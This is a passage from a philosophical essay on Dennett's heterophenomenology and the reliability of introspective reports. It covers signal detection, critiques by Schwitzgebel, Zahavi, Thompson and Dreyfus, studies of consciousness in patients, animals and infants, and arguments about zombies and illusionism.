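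chance of "seen" when there is none = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The table compares three people with the same sensitivity, d′ = 1.5. The unbiased subject puts her criterion halfway between the peaks. The cautious subject requires more evidence than she does, and the eager one requires less. The last two columns depend on the light appearing on half of the trials.

| Subject | c | Says "seen" when there is a light | Says "seen" when there is none | Chance of a light if she says "seen" | Chance of a light if she says "not seen" |
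|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 65% | 12% |
| Unbiased | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 23% |
| Cautious | 0.75 | 50% | 7% | 88% | 35% |

All three subjects are equally good at telling a light from a blank. An experimenter who took their answers at face value would conclude that the cautious subject misses half the lights and the eager one hardly any. The experimenter would also overlook that "seen" is stronger evidence of a light when the cautious subject says it, and "not seen" is stronger evidence of a blank when the eager one does.

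Signal detection theory, which Dennett cited against Goldman, does show that psychophysicists don't simply believe a subject who says "yes", but it doesn't support suspending judgement either. Before asking, the experimenter thought a light was 50 per cent likely, and each figure in the last two columns shows how far he should move from that estimate after hearing the answer.

We can try the same reasoning on an experience. Suppose the investigator begins by thinking it as likely as not that the woman with the two drawings had an experience of a shape turning. Suppose also that people who have this experience report it 90 per cent of the time, and that people who don't have it report it 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because "I turned it in my head" is the natural thing to say. Once she reports it, the probability that she had it is

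(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

Now suppose that people report it 90 per cent of the time whether they have the experience or not:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5

Her report is then no evidence of whether she had the experience, however sincere she is. The investigator still has to explain why people nearly always say the same thing. The cause might be a leading question, or a popular theory about how anyone would compare two shapes. Dennett's position is strong here, because his investigator records the report and looks for its causes whether or not she had the experience.

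The starting probability also matters. If the investigator had thought the experience only 10 per cent likely, the subject's report would raise the probability to just 25 per cent, even with the first pair of rates. This is one reason to accept a complaint of toothache more readily than a claim to have seen a colour that nobody else has seen.

The dispute over default trust is largely about what error rates to assume for reports of experience before anyone has measured them. A critical phenomenologist assumes that people seldom report experiences they haven't had. A strictly neutral investigator assumes nothing about the rates, so he can't estimate from a report how likely it is that the person had the experience.

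To measure the 90 and the 30, an investigator would have to sort people into those who had the experience and those who didn't, and then count how many in each group reported it. The equivalent is easy with the faint light, because the experimenter controls when it appears. But the experimenter doesn't control whether the subject experiences it, so can't sort people by experience in the same way. When the cautious subject says "not seen" to a light, she may have had a glimpse that she thought too doubtful to mention, or she may have experienced nothing, and her d′ and c are the same in both cases. A brain scan could separate the two only if researchers already knew which brain activity goes with a glimpse, and they would have to learn this from people who say that they had one.

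*Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* (2019) uses problems like this and ideas from the theory of measurement to argue that introspective reports cannot do much to justify claims about consciousness. This seems too pessimistic, because investigators can start with easier cases. Velmans very much doubted that scientists who are cautious about faint stimuli stay cautious about bright lights, loud sounds and intense pains, or about their own experience of them. In these cases people's reports agree with one another, with what the experimenter did to them and with how they behave. An investigator can accept these reports provisionally, look for brain activity that goes with them, and then use that activity to judge the doubtful reports. If the results conflict, she can question the reports she started with.

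Dennett also starts this way, since he wants any theory of consciousness to fit most of our everyday assumptions about what we are conscious of. But we hold these assumptions because we believe ourselves and one another. Goldman is therefore right that we have to place some trust in people's reports before we can check any of them, though we need not trust reports beyond the easy cases or keep trusting them after they fail a check.

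An error that everyone shared would be hard to find by comparing reports, because the reports would agree. Encouragingly, one such error, the false belief that we see colour out to the edges of vision, was discovered because experimenters could test its consequences without first deciding whose reports to trust.

### The last word on how things seem

In the emails, Dennett insisted to Goldman that he did trust subjects about how things seem to them, and said that scientists take people's introspective reports to be fine accounts of this. Schwitzgebel thinks even that is too much trust. He agrees with Dennett that people are often badly wrong about their own experience, and he can't see why Dennett, having shown this, still gives them "total, dictatorial authority" over anything.

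One of the three forms of subjects' authority that Schwitzgebel examined is like a novelist's authority over his characters, which is complete only because there are no facts for him to get wrong. Dennett's other comparison, between beliefs and abstractions such as centres of mass, does not support complete authority either. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Dennett on Fictions about Consciousness*, pointed out that the rules for talking about such "theoretical fictions" are very nearly those of literal speech, so someone who locates a hoop's centre of mass on the rim is mistaken.

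Dennett gave subjects authority over their account of how things seem to them, then added "about what it is like to be you", which can be read in two ways. If he meant that subjects have the last word on their account, he was right, but the claim is modest. Since Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat, however, philosophers have used "what it is like" to mean conscious experience itself. If Dennett meant that subjects have the last word on that, he contradicted his own view that they can be wrong about it. Elsewhere in the same book he says that since subjects are apparently sincere, we grant that what they say must be what it is like to them, which suggests the second reading.

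Schwitzgebel considered a reading that would save the passage, but gave it up. His five-year-old son Davy noticed that the refrigerator light was on whenever he opened the door, and concluded that it was always on. Davy was wrong, but it is *like* the light is always on, since it is on whenever anyone needs it. Perhaps, in the same way, our vision isn't full of detail but is like something that is, because we can get any detail by looking. Schwitzgebel rejected this reading because "what it is like" to be someone does not normally mean what being them resembles, and because people can be wrong about resemblances too.

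He would rather compare the subject to a witness in court. Only the witness decides what her testimony is, but the jury, though it listens carefully, does not assume that she is right. Unlike a novelist, she is trying to describe something that happened, and other evidence may show that it didn't happen as she says. This is a better comparison than Dennett's, and Dennett could adopt it without giving up anything his method needs, since an investigator can record testimony before judging whether it is true.

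The third form comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who in 1970 defined incorrigible belief. A person's belief is incorrigible if no accepted procedure would make it rational to conclude that it is false, given that she believes it. An incorrigible belief can therefore be false, but nobody could have good grounds for saying so. Dennett held that people's opinions about their own mental lives are incorrigible "in a limited way", since they may be wrong with no way to correct them.

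Schwitzgebel answers with an imaginary island, Noo-Na, that only you have visited. You come back and describe a flower, including its internal structure. You are obviously the best authority on it. But botanists know very similar flowers from nearby islands, and all of those flowers differ from your description in one key feature. The botanists have good theoretical reasons to expect that feature not to vary, and they can easily explain how an amateur could misperceive it. They may reasonably correct you, even if you object strenuously. Schwitzgebel thinks enough outside evidence could justify overruling a report of experience in the same way, and that Dennett himself overruled people who say their peripheral vision is full of detail.

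The example refutes the idea that nobody could ever correct such a report. Rorty's definition of incorrigibility is a little weaker, because it refers only to the procedures people accept at the time. By that standard, the woman's report that the shape was greyish may well be incorrigible today but corrigible in fifty years. Dennett's example, as a commenter on *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology* describes it, is a robot with so many generations of makeshift repairs that engineers could correct its reports about itself in theory but do better, in practice, to treat them as incorrigible. Incorrigibility of this kind shows only that other people lack the means to check, and it gives the woman no special insight into her own experience.

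In *Heterophenomenology Reconsidered*, Dennett replied to Schwitzgebel by imagining a people without technology who come across machines and describe them as plants and animals. They have final authority on how the machines strike them and which comparisons they find natural, but not on what the machines are or how they work. Dennett thinks subjects describing their experience are in the same position.

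Looking back after Dennett's death, Schwitzgebel (2024) wrote that this kind of authority had seemed to him "far too weak". If people have authority only over their choice of metaphor, he saw little point in making so much of it. He can choose to describe the Sun as an all-penetrating eye, but that shows nothing interesting about how well he knows the Sun.

I think Dennett's reply explains how someone can have the last word on one thing while being wrong about another, and it makes the subjects' descriptions worth more than Schwitzgebel allows. Suppose some people always call a tractor an animal and a wind turbine a plant. An engineer who had seen neither machine could guess that the first moves around and the second stays in one place, but only because they had looked at the machines and chosen comparisons that fit. Someone who had never seen a tractor could call it an animal with just as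 much authority over his own words, and the engineer would learn nothing. So the reply doesn't justify saying that people have authority about what it is like to be them.

After discussing the matter with Dennett at a conference in 2007, Schwitzgebel (2007) suggested on his blog that Dennett runs together two senses of "seem". If you say that it seems to you that the Democrats will lose, you are expressing a judgement, and nobody is likely to know better than you whether you hold it. If you say that thirty degrees of your visual field seem clear all at once, you may be expressing a judgement, but you may also be describing the experience behind it, and then you could easily be wrong. On this interpretation, you have almost unchallengeable authority over your judgements but no special authority over the experience. Dennett endorsed the interpretation by email, though Schwitzgebel warned that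 he might change his mind.

Piccinini objected that on this reading the subject's authority has nothing to do with consciousness, since anyone who says that it will rain can retreat to saying that it seems to him that it will rain. Schwitzgebel agreed that Dennett had been somewhat misleading, and said that the alternative was to read him as contradicting himself. Piccinini also doubted that people have unchallengeable authority even over their judgements, since they can misstate them. Dennett's own procedure supports this doubt, because the stenographers correct the subject's slips and the investigator refuses to believe that a two-second task was exhausting.

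The interpretation also fits badly with Dennett's 2001 reply to Goldman that nobody had yet shown any fact about how things seem to a person beyond what she judges and how she behaves. Schwitzgebel's second sense of "seem" requires such a fact, because there has to be something in her stream of experience for her judgement to get wrong. Dennett needs something similar to claim that consciousness "doesn't contain half of what people think is there". He could instead say that people are wrong about how much their brains take in at a glance, which an experimenter can measure without asking them how anything seems. Goldman would reply that this describes what their brains do and leaves out how the scene looks to them.

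## Whether the method leaves any data out

Others besides Goldman thought Dennett's method left something out. In 2003 Dennett wrote that it covers "all the ground" of human consciousness, and in 2007 a group of philosophers, many of them readers of Husserl, published their reasons for doubting this. He usually replied either that the investigator could record the missing item as one more belief or that the critic had reinvented heterophenomenology.

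### What Husserl was doing

Zahavi argues that Dennett misreads the Phenomenological tradition when he groups Husserl with the introspectionists Wundt and Titchener. In *Logical Investigations*, which he regarded as his breakthrough, Husserl argues against the idea that logic is a branch of psychology, and he analyses meaning, pictures, and the relation of parts to wholes. Later Phenomenologists rejected or refined many of these analyses, but Zahavi knows of none who did so by claiming to have introspected better. They wanted to know what experience has to be like for anything to appear to us as a physical object, a memory or another person.

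Zahavi also says that Husserl bracketed the world, or stopped taking it for granted, to examine how it appears to us, not to look at the contents of his own mind. To describe the difference between hearing a foghorn and seeing the full moon, for example, you attend to the foghorn and the moon.

Dennett replied that he could not see how the approach Zahavi favoured differed from heterophenomenology. Zahavi is persuasive about Husserl, but his correction doesn't show that a catalogue of beliefs leaves out any data. A philosopher who asks what makes it possible to experience a solid object is not collecting facts about what the woman with the two drawings experienced.

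Another of Zahavi's objections matters more to an investigator. He says that if she may use only what she can observe from outside, she can't draw on her own experience to understand what her subjects are talking about. Vallor (2008) goes further in *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science* and argues that the method is incoherent, because any science Dennett hopes for would get its authority from the kind of evidence he treats as fiction.

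Dennett's rules let an investigator use her own experience to understand the word "toothache" or to think of a question, but she cannot offer it as the result. A colour-blind psychologist could run a sound experiment on how people name colours, though she would probably overlook some questions that colleagues with normal colour vision would think of at once. Dennett's comparison with fiction applies only to the world the subject describes, so the investigator does not have to treat the tape recorder as fictional.

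### The purple cow

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett asks readers to imagine a purple cow, then asks whether she was facing left or right and whether they could see her udder. The philosopher Eduard Marbach, an editor of Husserl's writings on imagination, objected in 1994 that an investigator could list everything about the cow and still miss the structure of imagining her. You represent her as someone would see her, from a certain side and distance, without believing that anybody is seeing her, has seen her or ever will. You don't look at a picture of her in your mind. Marbach thinks you can discover this structure only by reflecting on your own case.

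Thompson (2007) uses Marbach's analysis in *Look again* to distinguish activities that a catalogue might treat as the same. His example is the physicist Ernst Mach, who drew the view from his own couch. When Mach remembers that view, he represents the room as something he once saw. When he imagines his books in a different order, he represents how they would look, without believing that he ever saw them that way. When he looks at his drawing, he sees a sheet of paper and also sees the room in it. He might give the same report in all three cases, that the bookshelf is on the left.

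Thompson adds Jean-Paul Sartre's observation that an imagined cube can't surprise you as a real object can. If you walk round what looks like a cube, you may find that it isn't one, but an imagined cube is a cube only as long as you mean it to be. So when the woman says that the grey shape turned until it matched, Thompson thinks she is simulating the experience of seeing the object turn, not describing a discovery she made by watching a model in her head.

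Dennett answered that heterophenomenologists treat such images as whatever the subject's reports are about, and leave open what the images are. If Mach can tell remembering from imagining, he can say which he was doing, and the investigator can write it down. This answers the charge that the method must leave out the structure of such experiences. But to ask about the difference, the investigator needs to know it exists, and she is more likely to know if someone like Marbach has reflected on it first. Dennett already allowed this kind of preparation when he said that scientists may try out their own experiments.

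Marbach and Thompson also make claims about what imagining is for everybody, and reflection on one's own case is poor evidence for such claims. Many people with aphantasia can tell you how many windows their house has, though they say they picture nothing. They may be doing what Marbach describes, but very faintly, or they may be doing something else entirely. A researcher would have to question them to find out.

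### A report is not a theory of the brain

Thompson's sharpest criticism is about how Dennett decides whether a report is true. In 1991 Dennett proposed comparing what subjects describe with what goes on in their brains. If the two are similar enough, the subjects were talking about those brain processes, and if not, they were mistaken. Thompson replies that someone who says "I visualised one of them being rotated" is describing what she, a person, did. She has no opinion on how her neurons store shapes, so finding that they store shapes as something like sentences would not prove her wrong. Similarly, if you say you walked to the shop, you are not claiming that your muscle fibres walked.

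Goldman calls Dennett's reading of such reports "architecturally loaded", meaning that it treats them as claims about how the brain is built. He proposes that whenever investigators can read a report either way, they should choose the reading that makes no such claim.

This is fair criticism of what Dennett wrote in 1991, though he was more flexible elsewhere. He allowed that Shakey the robot could truthfully say it drew white lines, and in 2007 he called the truth of people's claims about rotating images a judgement call. Experimenters can also test a report without looking at the brain at all. Michael Cohen's participants told him that nothing was odd about the colours, and he refuted them by showing them the grey edges again. (Thompson is wrong on one detail, since he says that Shepard and Metzler collected no introspective reports in their original study, but all eight of their subjects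 described imagining the rotation.)

### Running for a streetcar

In *Heterophenomenology*, Dreyfus and Kelly (2007) claim that the catalogue contains both too much and too little. They borrow Sartre's example of a man running after a streetcar, so absorbed that he has no thought of himself. Suppose he is wearing a microphone and pants, "Getting closer." Dennett's investigator would write that the subject believes he is getting closer. Dreyfus and Kelly say this adds a belief and a self that were not in the man's experience.

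Dreyfus and Kelly also accuse Dennett of treating movements as expressions of belief. A disc surrounded by small discs looks bigger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones, but people reaching for the two discs tend to open their fingers to about the same width. On their account, Dennett would count the width of the grip as expressing a belief that the discs are equal. The same person would then believe both that the discs are equal and that they are not, which seems an odd way to describe someone picking up a disc.

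The first complaint is weak if we use the thin notion of belief that Miłkowski attributes to Dennett. Saying that the runner believes he is getting closer then means little more than that he would sincerely assert it and would be surprised to see the streetcar pull away. The words "I believe" need not have run through his mind. The complaint about the grip is stronger. In 2007 Dennett suggested that brain events which adjust our behaviour without becoming widely available might be unconscious seemings of a sort. That removes the contradiction, but it means investigators can't treat every sensible movement as a report of how things seem.

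Dreyfus and Kelly think the catalogue leaves out the pull that situations exert on us. You are walking along a museum wall when a huge painting catches your attention, and you feel pushed to step back from it. You step back without deciding to, and a tension eases until you are at a distance that feels right. The feeling is not a belief, because you could believe that you were too close to the painting, or even that it was inviting you to back away, without feeling any push. They add that the feeling fades if you stop to examine it.

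Dreyfus and Kelly are right that feeling pushed back from a painting differs from believing that you felt it. But a catalogue entry only has to identify what a theory should explain, and "she felt pushed back until she was about three metres away" does that rather well. It doesn't have to reproduce the feeling, just as a seismologist's list of earthquakes doesn't have to reproduce the shaking. If the feeling vanishes whenever anyone examines it, Dreyfus and Kelly must have learned about it from memory, as their readers do, and an investigator could ask museum visitors what they remember. She could also film where people stop in front of paintings of different sizes. In *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority*, Zahavi remarks that when Dennett concludes that people are persistently wrong about their own mental states, he begins to sound rather like Dreyfus.

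The philosopher Charles Siewert defends a more modest approach, plain phenomenology, in which philosophers draw distinctions by reflecting on their own experience and need no outside theory to justify them. One of his examples is that things seem to keep their shape or colour while their appearance changes. When you tilt a dinner plate, the way it looks to you changes, but you still judge it to be round. That is a reason to distinguish how things look from what we judge about them, a distinction Dennett refused to draw.

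Siewert also points out that further reflection can correct earlier mistakes. Someone may carelessly agree that seeing is like having a picture that is equally sharp right to its edges, then consider a few examples and realise that she never believed this. So her first answer did not settle even what she believed, and Dennett was wrong to give her "total, dictatorial authority" over it. Dennett saw little disagreement with Siewert and left the rest for another occasion. That is a pity, because the plate is a harder case for him than the streetcar. He would presumably say that the woman tilting it makes a second judgement, about how it looks, and Siewert would ask what that judgement is about.

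### Training people to notice more

Dennett argued that an experience you don't believe you have is as inaccessible to you as to the investigator. Thompson answers with everyday cases, such as a mood that colours a whole afternoon, a flash of emotion, or what it is like to be absorbed in skilled work. People often have no beliefs about these experiences at the time, but a good question or some practice can help them notice them. He concludes that investigators who train and interview their subjects get data that Dennett's method would miss.

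In 1999 the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Jonathan Shear described the sort of investigator this would require as an "empathic resonator", who knows the kind of experience under study at first hand and meets the subject as a member of the same kind. They still wanted this investigator to keep some critical distance. Dennett agreed that investigators should know their subject, but asked what empathy adds to good interpretation. Can't slender researchers study the obese, he asked, or unmusical ones study musicians? He argued that if such expertise is necessary, we would find out when researchers without it tried and failed.

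Varela's programme, neurophenomenology, combines trained reports with brain recordings. In a 2002 experiment, Antoine Lutz, Varela and others asked four people to look at a pattern of dots and press a button when a three-dimensional shape emerged from it. After each trial, the participants described their state just before the shape appeared. During practice they had worked out stable categories for these states, such as steadily ready, ready but distracted, and unprepared. The researchers sorted the electrical brain recordings by category and found different patterns of synchrony, some of them before the shape appeared. Thompson points out that researchers would usually treat such variation as noise.

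This is good evidence that the subjects' words tracked something. But the patterns differed from person to person, and with four subjects it's hard to tell whether the training revealed these states or partly produced them. Tewes (2023), in *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness*, similarly asks how researchers using guided interviews, like those that helped people remember swapped photographs, can ensure that subjects are not merely constructing an experience as they put it into words.

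Hurlburt avoids part of this problem by using a beeper to choose moments at random and then asking subjects about them. He expects subjects to describe these moments badly at first and to improve with each interview. In 2008 he and Christopher Heavey described ten moments from each of 30 students. Inner speech, inner images, feelings, attention to some sensation, and thinking without words or images each occurred in about a quarter of the moments. Külpe's and Titchener's laboratories had disagreed about the last of these, which they called "imageless thought". Hurlburt's students had no stake in that dispute, but the same interviewers had trained them all, so researchers elsewhere would need to replicate the result.

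Dennett counted these programmes as heterophenomenology because the researchers had studied people other than themselves. Thompson writes, conversely, that Phenomenology has encompassed heterophenomenology, or at least its possibility, from the start. Jean-Michel Roy argues in *Heterophenomenology and phenomenological skepticism* that the distinction between heterophenomenology and autophenomenology is misconceived, because heterophenomenology shares the essential features of autophenomenology.

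The labels don't matter much when each side can treat the other's method as part of its own. Dennett is right that his rules permit all these studies, but that is because they cover how to handle a report once an investigator has it and include very little on how to get a good one. Two laboratories could follow the rules faultlessly, one by asking students a single question and the other by training four people for weeks, and compile quite different catalogues, with no basis in the rules for preferring either.

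That makes the method incomplete, as Thompson says, but it is still useful because it requires investigators to ask whether training produced what their subjects report, which Titchener did not do. People who teach others to notice more need to ask the same question.

### When nobody gives a report

Heterophenomenologists start from what people say or signal, so they seem to have no data when a subject does neither. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by finding physical signs that accompany experience.

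If a screen shows stripes drifting left to one eye and stripes drifting right to the other, people usually see one set at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. The eyes drift along with the stripes and flick back, and the drift generally matches the direction the person says she sees. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues checked this by having people press buttons while a camera tracked their eyes. They then had people watch without pressing anything and used the eye movements to infer what they were seeing. Activity in the visual and parietal areas still changed with each switch, but the frontal activity that had accompanied the switches disappeared, so it had apparently come from the task of reporting.

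These "no-report" experiments depend on earlier reports, because the experimenters learned what the eye movements meant by asking people. They also assume that eye movements still match what people would report when nobody asks them, though the two sometimes differ even when people are asked. In 2011 Miriam Spering, Marc Pomplun and Marisa Carrasco showed each eye a set of stripes moving in a different direction, after weakening one set. People said they saw only one direction, but their eyes followed the average of the two. A heterophenomenologist can use eye movements as evidence of what a person would have said, but she should trust them only about as far as is justified by tests that compare them with button-press reports.

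Some patients who seem unresponsive can still report. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a 23-year-old woman, diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. Her brain activity changed in the same way as healthy volunteers'. In a later study of 54 patients, one man answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other, and got five out of six right. The imagined scenes served as agreed signals, just as button presses can. In 2012 Owen's team asked another patient, Scott Routley, whether he was in pain, and he signalled that he was not. Heterophenomenologists can catalogue his answer like any other report of experience.

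Researchers can learn much less from silence. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands could follow them in a brain scan or a recording of the brain's electrical activity. But only 43 of the 112 patients who did respond visibly showed a response on the same tests. The tests therefore missed 62 per cent of the patients known to be able to follow commands, so a patient who fails them may well be conscious.

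Animals can learn something close to a report. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could touch a light in the blind half of their view almost perfectly. But when the experimenters gave them a way to signal that there was no light, they used it for lights in the blind half. Their signals conflicted with their touches, much as D.B.'s statements that he saw nothing conflicted with his guesses.

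An investigator can say, in Dennett's terms, that the monkey takes there to be no light. This doesn't require a verbal report, since Dennett regards verbal reports as the best evidence of beliefs but not the only evidence, as Miłkowski points out in *A Note on Heterophenomenology*. It is much less clear that the monkey has any belief about how things look to it, and those are the beliefs Dennett wanted to catalogue. According to Zahavi, Dennett was prepared in 1993 to say that we may be deluded in thinking animals are conscious, and that we merely presume that infants experience anything.

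David Rosenthal faces a similar difficulty, because he holds that a mental state is conscious only if the creature is aware of being in it, typically by having a thought about it. In his last published comment on Rosenthal's work, Dennett challenged him over the conscious states of animals. Rosenthal (2025) replied too late for Dennett to read it. Many researchers are now less hesitant than Dennett was. Dozens of scientists and philosophers signed the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates.

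Infants can't learn the monkeys' task, so researchers look for brain signals already found in adults. When a masked picture lasts just long enough for adults to say they saw it, a strong electrical wave appears in their brains about 300 milliseconds after the picture. In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues showed masked faces to 80 infants and found a similar wave at about the durations where they expected it. It began after about 900 milliseconds in five-month-olds and 750 milliseconds in those aged 12 and 15 months.

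The comparison may be weaker than it looked. Michael Cohen and colleagues found in 2020 that a late wave of this kind disappears in adults who see a picture but don't have to report it. If the adult wave comes from preparing a report, it is hard to say what a similar wave means in a baby, who can't give one. Bayne and others reviewed a wider range of evidence in 2023 and judged that consciousness probably emerges early, perhaps by birth. All this evidence relies on signs that researchers first checked in older people. No one can check those signs in infants by asking them once they grow up, because adults don't remember being five months old.

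## Whether the method leads to the view that consciousness is an illusion

An investigator who follows Dennett's method need not decide whether a baby, a monkey or the woman with the two drawings has any experience. But Dennett himself wrote of qualia in 1994, "I deny that there are any such properties," though he agreed wholeheartedly that there seem to be. Velmans quotes the passage as evidence that heterophenomenology was never neutral. Dennett claimed that his method leaves out no subjective phenomena, and Velmans answers that this is true only if no such phenomena exist.

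Dennett replied that critics like Velmans had confused his starting point with his conclusion. He came to deny qualia when he tried to explain people's recorded beliefs, and another theorist could use the same records to defend qualia. In 2003 Dennett wrote that the method's neutrality leaves room for many theories, including "surprisingly austere, deflationary" ones like his own, which make consciousness more like stage magic than black magic. He suspected that some opponents described the problem in a way that ruled out such theories before anyone had tested them.

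Velmans also asked how aspirin could remove a false belief. An illusionist can easily answer that events in the nerves and brain make people believe that their teeth hurt, and that aspirin interferes with those events. The question is a problem only for someone who thinks that patients make up their pains.

In a more careful criticism, Zahavi finds a second principle in Dennett's work besides neutrality. Under this principle, which he calls metaphysical minimalism, investigators should assume only the things they need, and they need only beliefs to explain what people say about experience. An investigator who accepts beliefs can either leave open whether there are also experiences with felt qualities or deny that there are, but she can't do both. Although Dennett's method leaves open whether a subject is a zombie, he wrote in 1991 that we are all zombies. Zahavi adds that Dennett meant that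 people lack the private qualities that would set them apart from zombies, not that nobody is conscious.

The two principles do not conflict if an investigator applies them one after the other. The anthropologists who wrote down everything about Feenoman without taking sides could later conclude that the forest has no god. But Zahavi also noticed that Dennett was unclear about where the method ends. In 2001 Dennett included the search for whatever explains the beliefs, whereas in 2003 he called the method a way of organising data, not a theory. The method is neutral if it ends where he said in 2003. But Dennett also claims that a theory has nothing left to explain once it explains a subject's beliefs about her experience. That claim is not neutral, and an investigator can follow every rule about stenographers and speech acts without accepting it.

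### The zombie's catalogue

Suppose the woman with the two drawings has a zombie twin, whose body and brain work exactly as hers do but who has no experience. The twin says and does everything the woman does, so the investigator compiles the same catalogue for both, and their brain recordings match.

If zombies are possible, the investigator could explain every report and still not know whether he had been studying the conscious woman or her zombie twin. His theory would leave out whatever the woman has and her twin lacks, so Dennett would be wrong that his method covers everything. Rival methods would do no better. A critical phenomenologist, for instance, would believe the twin's complaint of toothache. The possibility of zombies also doesn't imply that any of our neighbours might well be zombies. Someone can think that a world with zombies is possible while holding that the laws of this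 world always join experience to brains like ours.

Illusionism does not follow merely from the impossibility of zombies, because zombies might be impossible for either of two reasons. Kearns, in *Could Daniel Dennett Be a Zombie?*, holds that experience is real and is something brains do. He thinks a brain like ours is enough to produce consciousness, so a creature without experience would need something else in its head, and scientists who looked inside would find out. Illusionism follows only from Dennett's reason, which is that qualia do not exist, so there is nothing for a zombie to lack.

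Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, cites a survey of professional philosophers on whether zombies are possible. About 36 per cent thought zombies are conceivable but not possible, 16 per cent that they are not even conceivable, and 23 per cent that they are possible. The rest were undecided or gave other answers.

### An argument from explained beliefs

The more direct route from heterophenomenology to illusionism begins with what Chalmers calls the meta-problem. In the 1990s he made famous the "hard problem" of why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem, without appealing to consciousness or anything like it. He counts this among the "easy" problems because saying that consciousness is mysterious is behaviour, and scientists know in principle how to explain behaviour.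 Dennett's investigator asks much the same question when he asks why the woman believes what she does.

Keith Frankish gave illusionism its name in 2016. According to Chalmers, Frankish wants to replace the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why experience seems to have qualities it lacks. When the woman has a toothache, some state of her brain makes her wince, complain and call the dentist. Her introspection represents that state as having a private, awful quality, but according to Frankish nothing has that quality.

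The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. People judge that they have qualia.
2. A physical account can explain these judgements without mentioning qualia.
3. If it can, the judgements are not evidence that qualia exist.
4. We have no other evidence for qualia.
5. So we have no reason to believe in them.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Some atheists similarly argue that psychologists can explain why people believe in God without supposing that God exists. The conclusion is only that the belief lacks support. Getting from there to illusionism also requires Zahavi's second principle, that we should not believe in things that explain nothing. Similarly, a chatbot's trained denials of being conscious are poor evidence but could still be true.

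### What people actually judge

Few people outside philosophy have any opinion about "qualia". Chalmers separates everyday reports, such as "I'm in pain", from what he calls problem reports, such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". He assumes that the inclination to make problem reports is widespread, but admits that psychologists have hardly studied it. In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people think science will have more trouble explaining things tied to subjective experience. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary people are much readier to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that ordinary people have no single idea of experience that covers both. Chalmers replies that "see" can easily mean just detecting something, while "pain" suggests a feeling.

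An illusionist who explains away only the problem reports has shown that people are wrong to think experience is non-physical or beyond explanation. This is weak illusionism, the view that experience exists but lacks some features people think it has. Strong illusionists say that experience, in the sense that interests Chalmers, does not exist. Chalmers argues, and Frankish agrees, that only the strong view could remove the hard problem. If the woman's tooth really does feel like something, we can still ask why, whether or not the feeling is physical.

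### Dennett's explanation of the judgements

The second step needs an account of how people come to make these judgements if there are no qualia to prompt them. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, starts with the senses. The eyes and ears turn light and sound into trains of electrical spikes in the nerves. Dennett says that the brain, unlike a television, never turns these signals back into colours and sounds. If it did, it would have to turn them into spikes again before anyone could say or do anything about them.

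Dennett imagines showing a film to Stone Age hunters. If they held the strip up to the light, they would see little coloured pictures and could decide that it wasn't magic. A DVD would puzzle them far more, because they would find no pictures on it. They would have to learn that a pattern can represent red without being red. Dennett thinks that believers in qualia make the hunters' mistake about the brain. He also describes an armed drone that looks for red crosses to avoid firing on ambulances. Its computer finds them by processing digits, so a screen inside the drone to display the picture would add weight without helping.

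A person may judge that there is a red stripe although nothing in her is red. If you stare at an American flag printed in complementary colours and then look at a white wall, you seem to see the flag with its usual red stripes. Dennett thinks the brain first judges that there is a red stripe, and that the experienced stripe, if there were such a thing, would be an effect of this judgement. Most of us assume the reverse, that a red stripe somewhere, at least in our experience, causes us to say there is one.

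Dennett takes the idea from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought we never see one event cause another. When we see a ball hit a window, we expect the glass to break because we have seen such things before, and we mistake that expectation for something we have seen in the world. Dennett's favourite example is a baby's cuteness. A baby's face gives us urges to cuddle and protect it. We expect these urges, and when they come, we think we have noticed a property of the baby.

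Colours are a harder case, since nobody expects to do anything in particular when they see navy blue. Dennett answers with Mr Clapgras, who wakes up one day with his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He can still name and sort colours perfectly, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded, and a neighbour's lime green car no longer annoys him. He notices that something is wrong, so he must have been expecting something else. This shows that colours arouse more expectations than we realise. But a believer in qualia will say that Mr Clapgras can still sort colours because they still look different to him. The story doesn't rule this out, since Dennett changed only the man's emotions.

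Block once took a test in which words flashed to the left or right of where he was looking, and he remarked that the ones on the left had seemed blurry. Dennett asked whether they were hard to read because they looked blurry or looked blurry because they were hard to read. Block agreed that he could not tell by introspection. The second explanation is probably right, as Dennett says, because most people process words mainly in the left hemisphere, which receives what appears on the right. But Block could still have had an experience of blur, even if difficulty in reading caused it. To conclude that he had no such experience, Dennett needs the further claim that Block only judged the words to be blurry.

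His account also has to explain why qualia seem so simple. He suggests that the brain gives us only a coarse summary of its own activity. If our eyesight were as coarse as our sense of smell, the sky would just go "birdish" whenever a bird flew past, and we would think this an indescribable quality. Musicians and wine tasters learn through training to pick out parts in what used to seem a simple sound or taste. He speculates that the need to explain ourselves to other people has kept the summary simple, much as languages tend to lose their hardest features when many outsiders have to learn them.

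This explains fairly well why the smell of violets seems to have no parts, but less well why anyone would think that science cannot account for the smell. Chalmers points out that we also have simple access to our beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and nobody finds that especially mysterious. So a coarse summary of what goes on inside us does not by itself produce the sense of a hard problem. He thinks that sense may arise because our experiences also seem to put us in direct contact with qualities such as redness, and he would like a physical explanation of that too.

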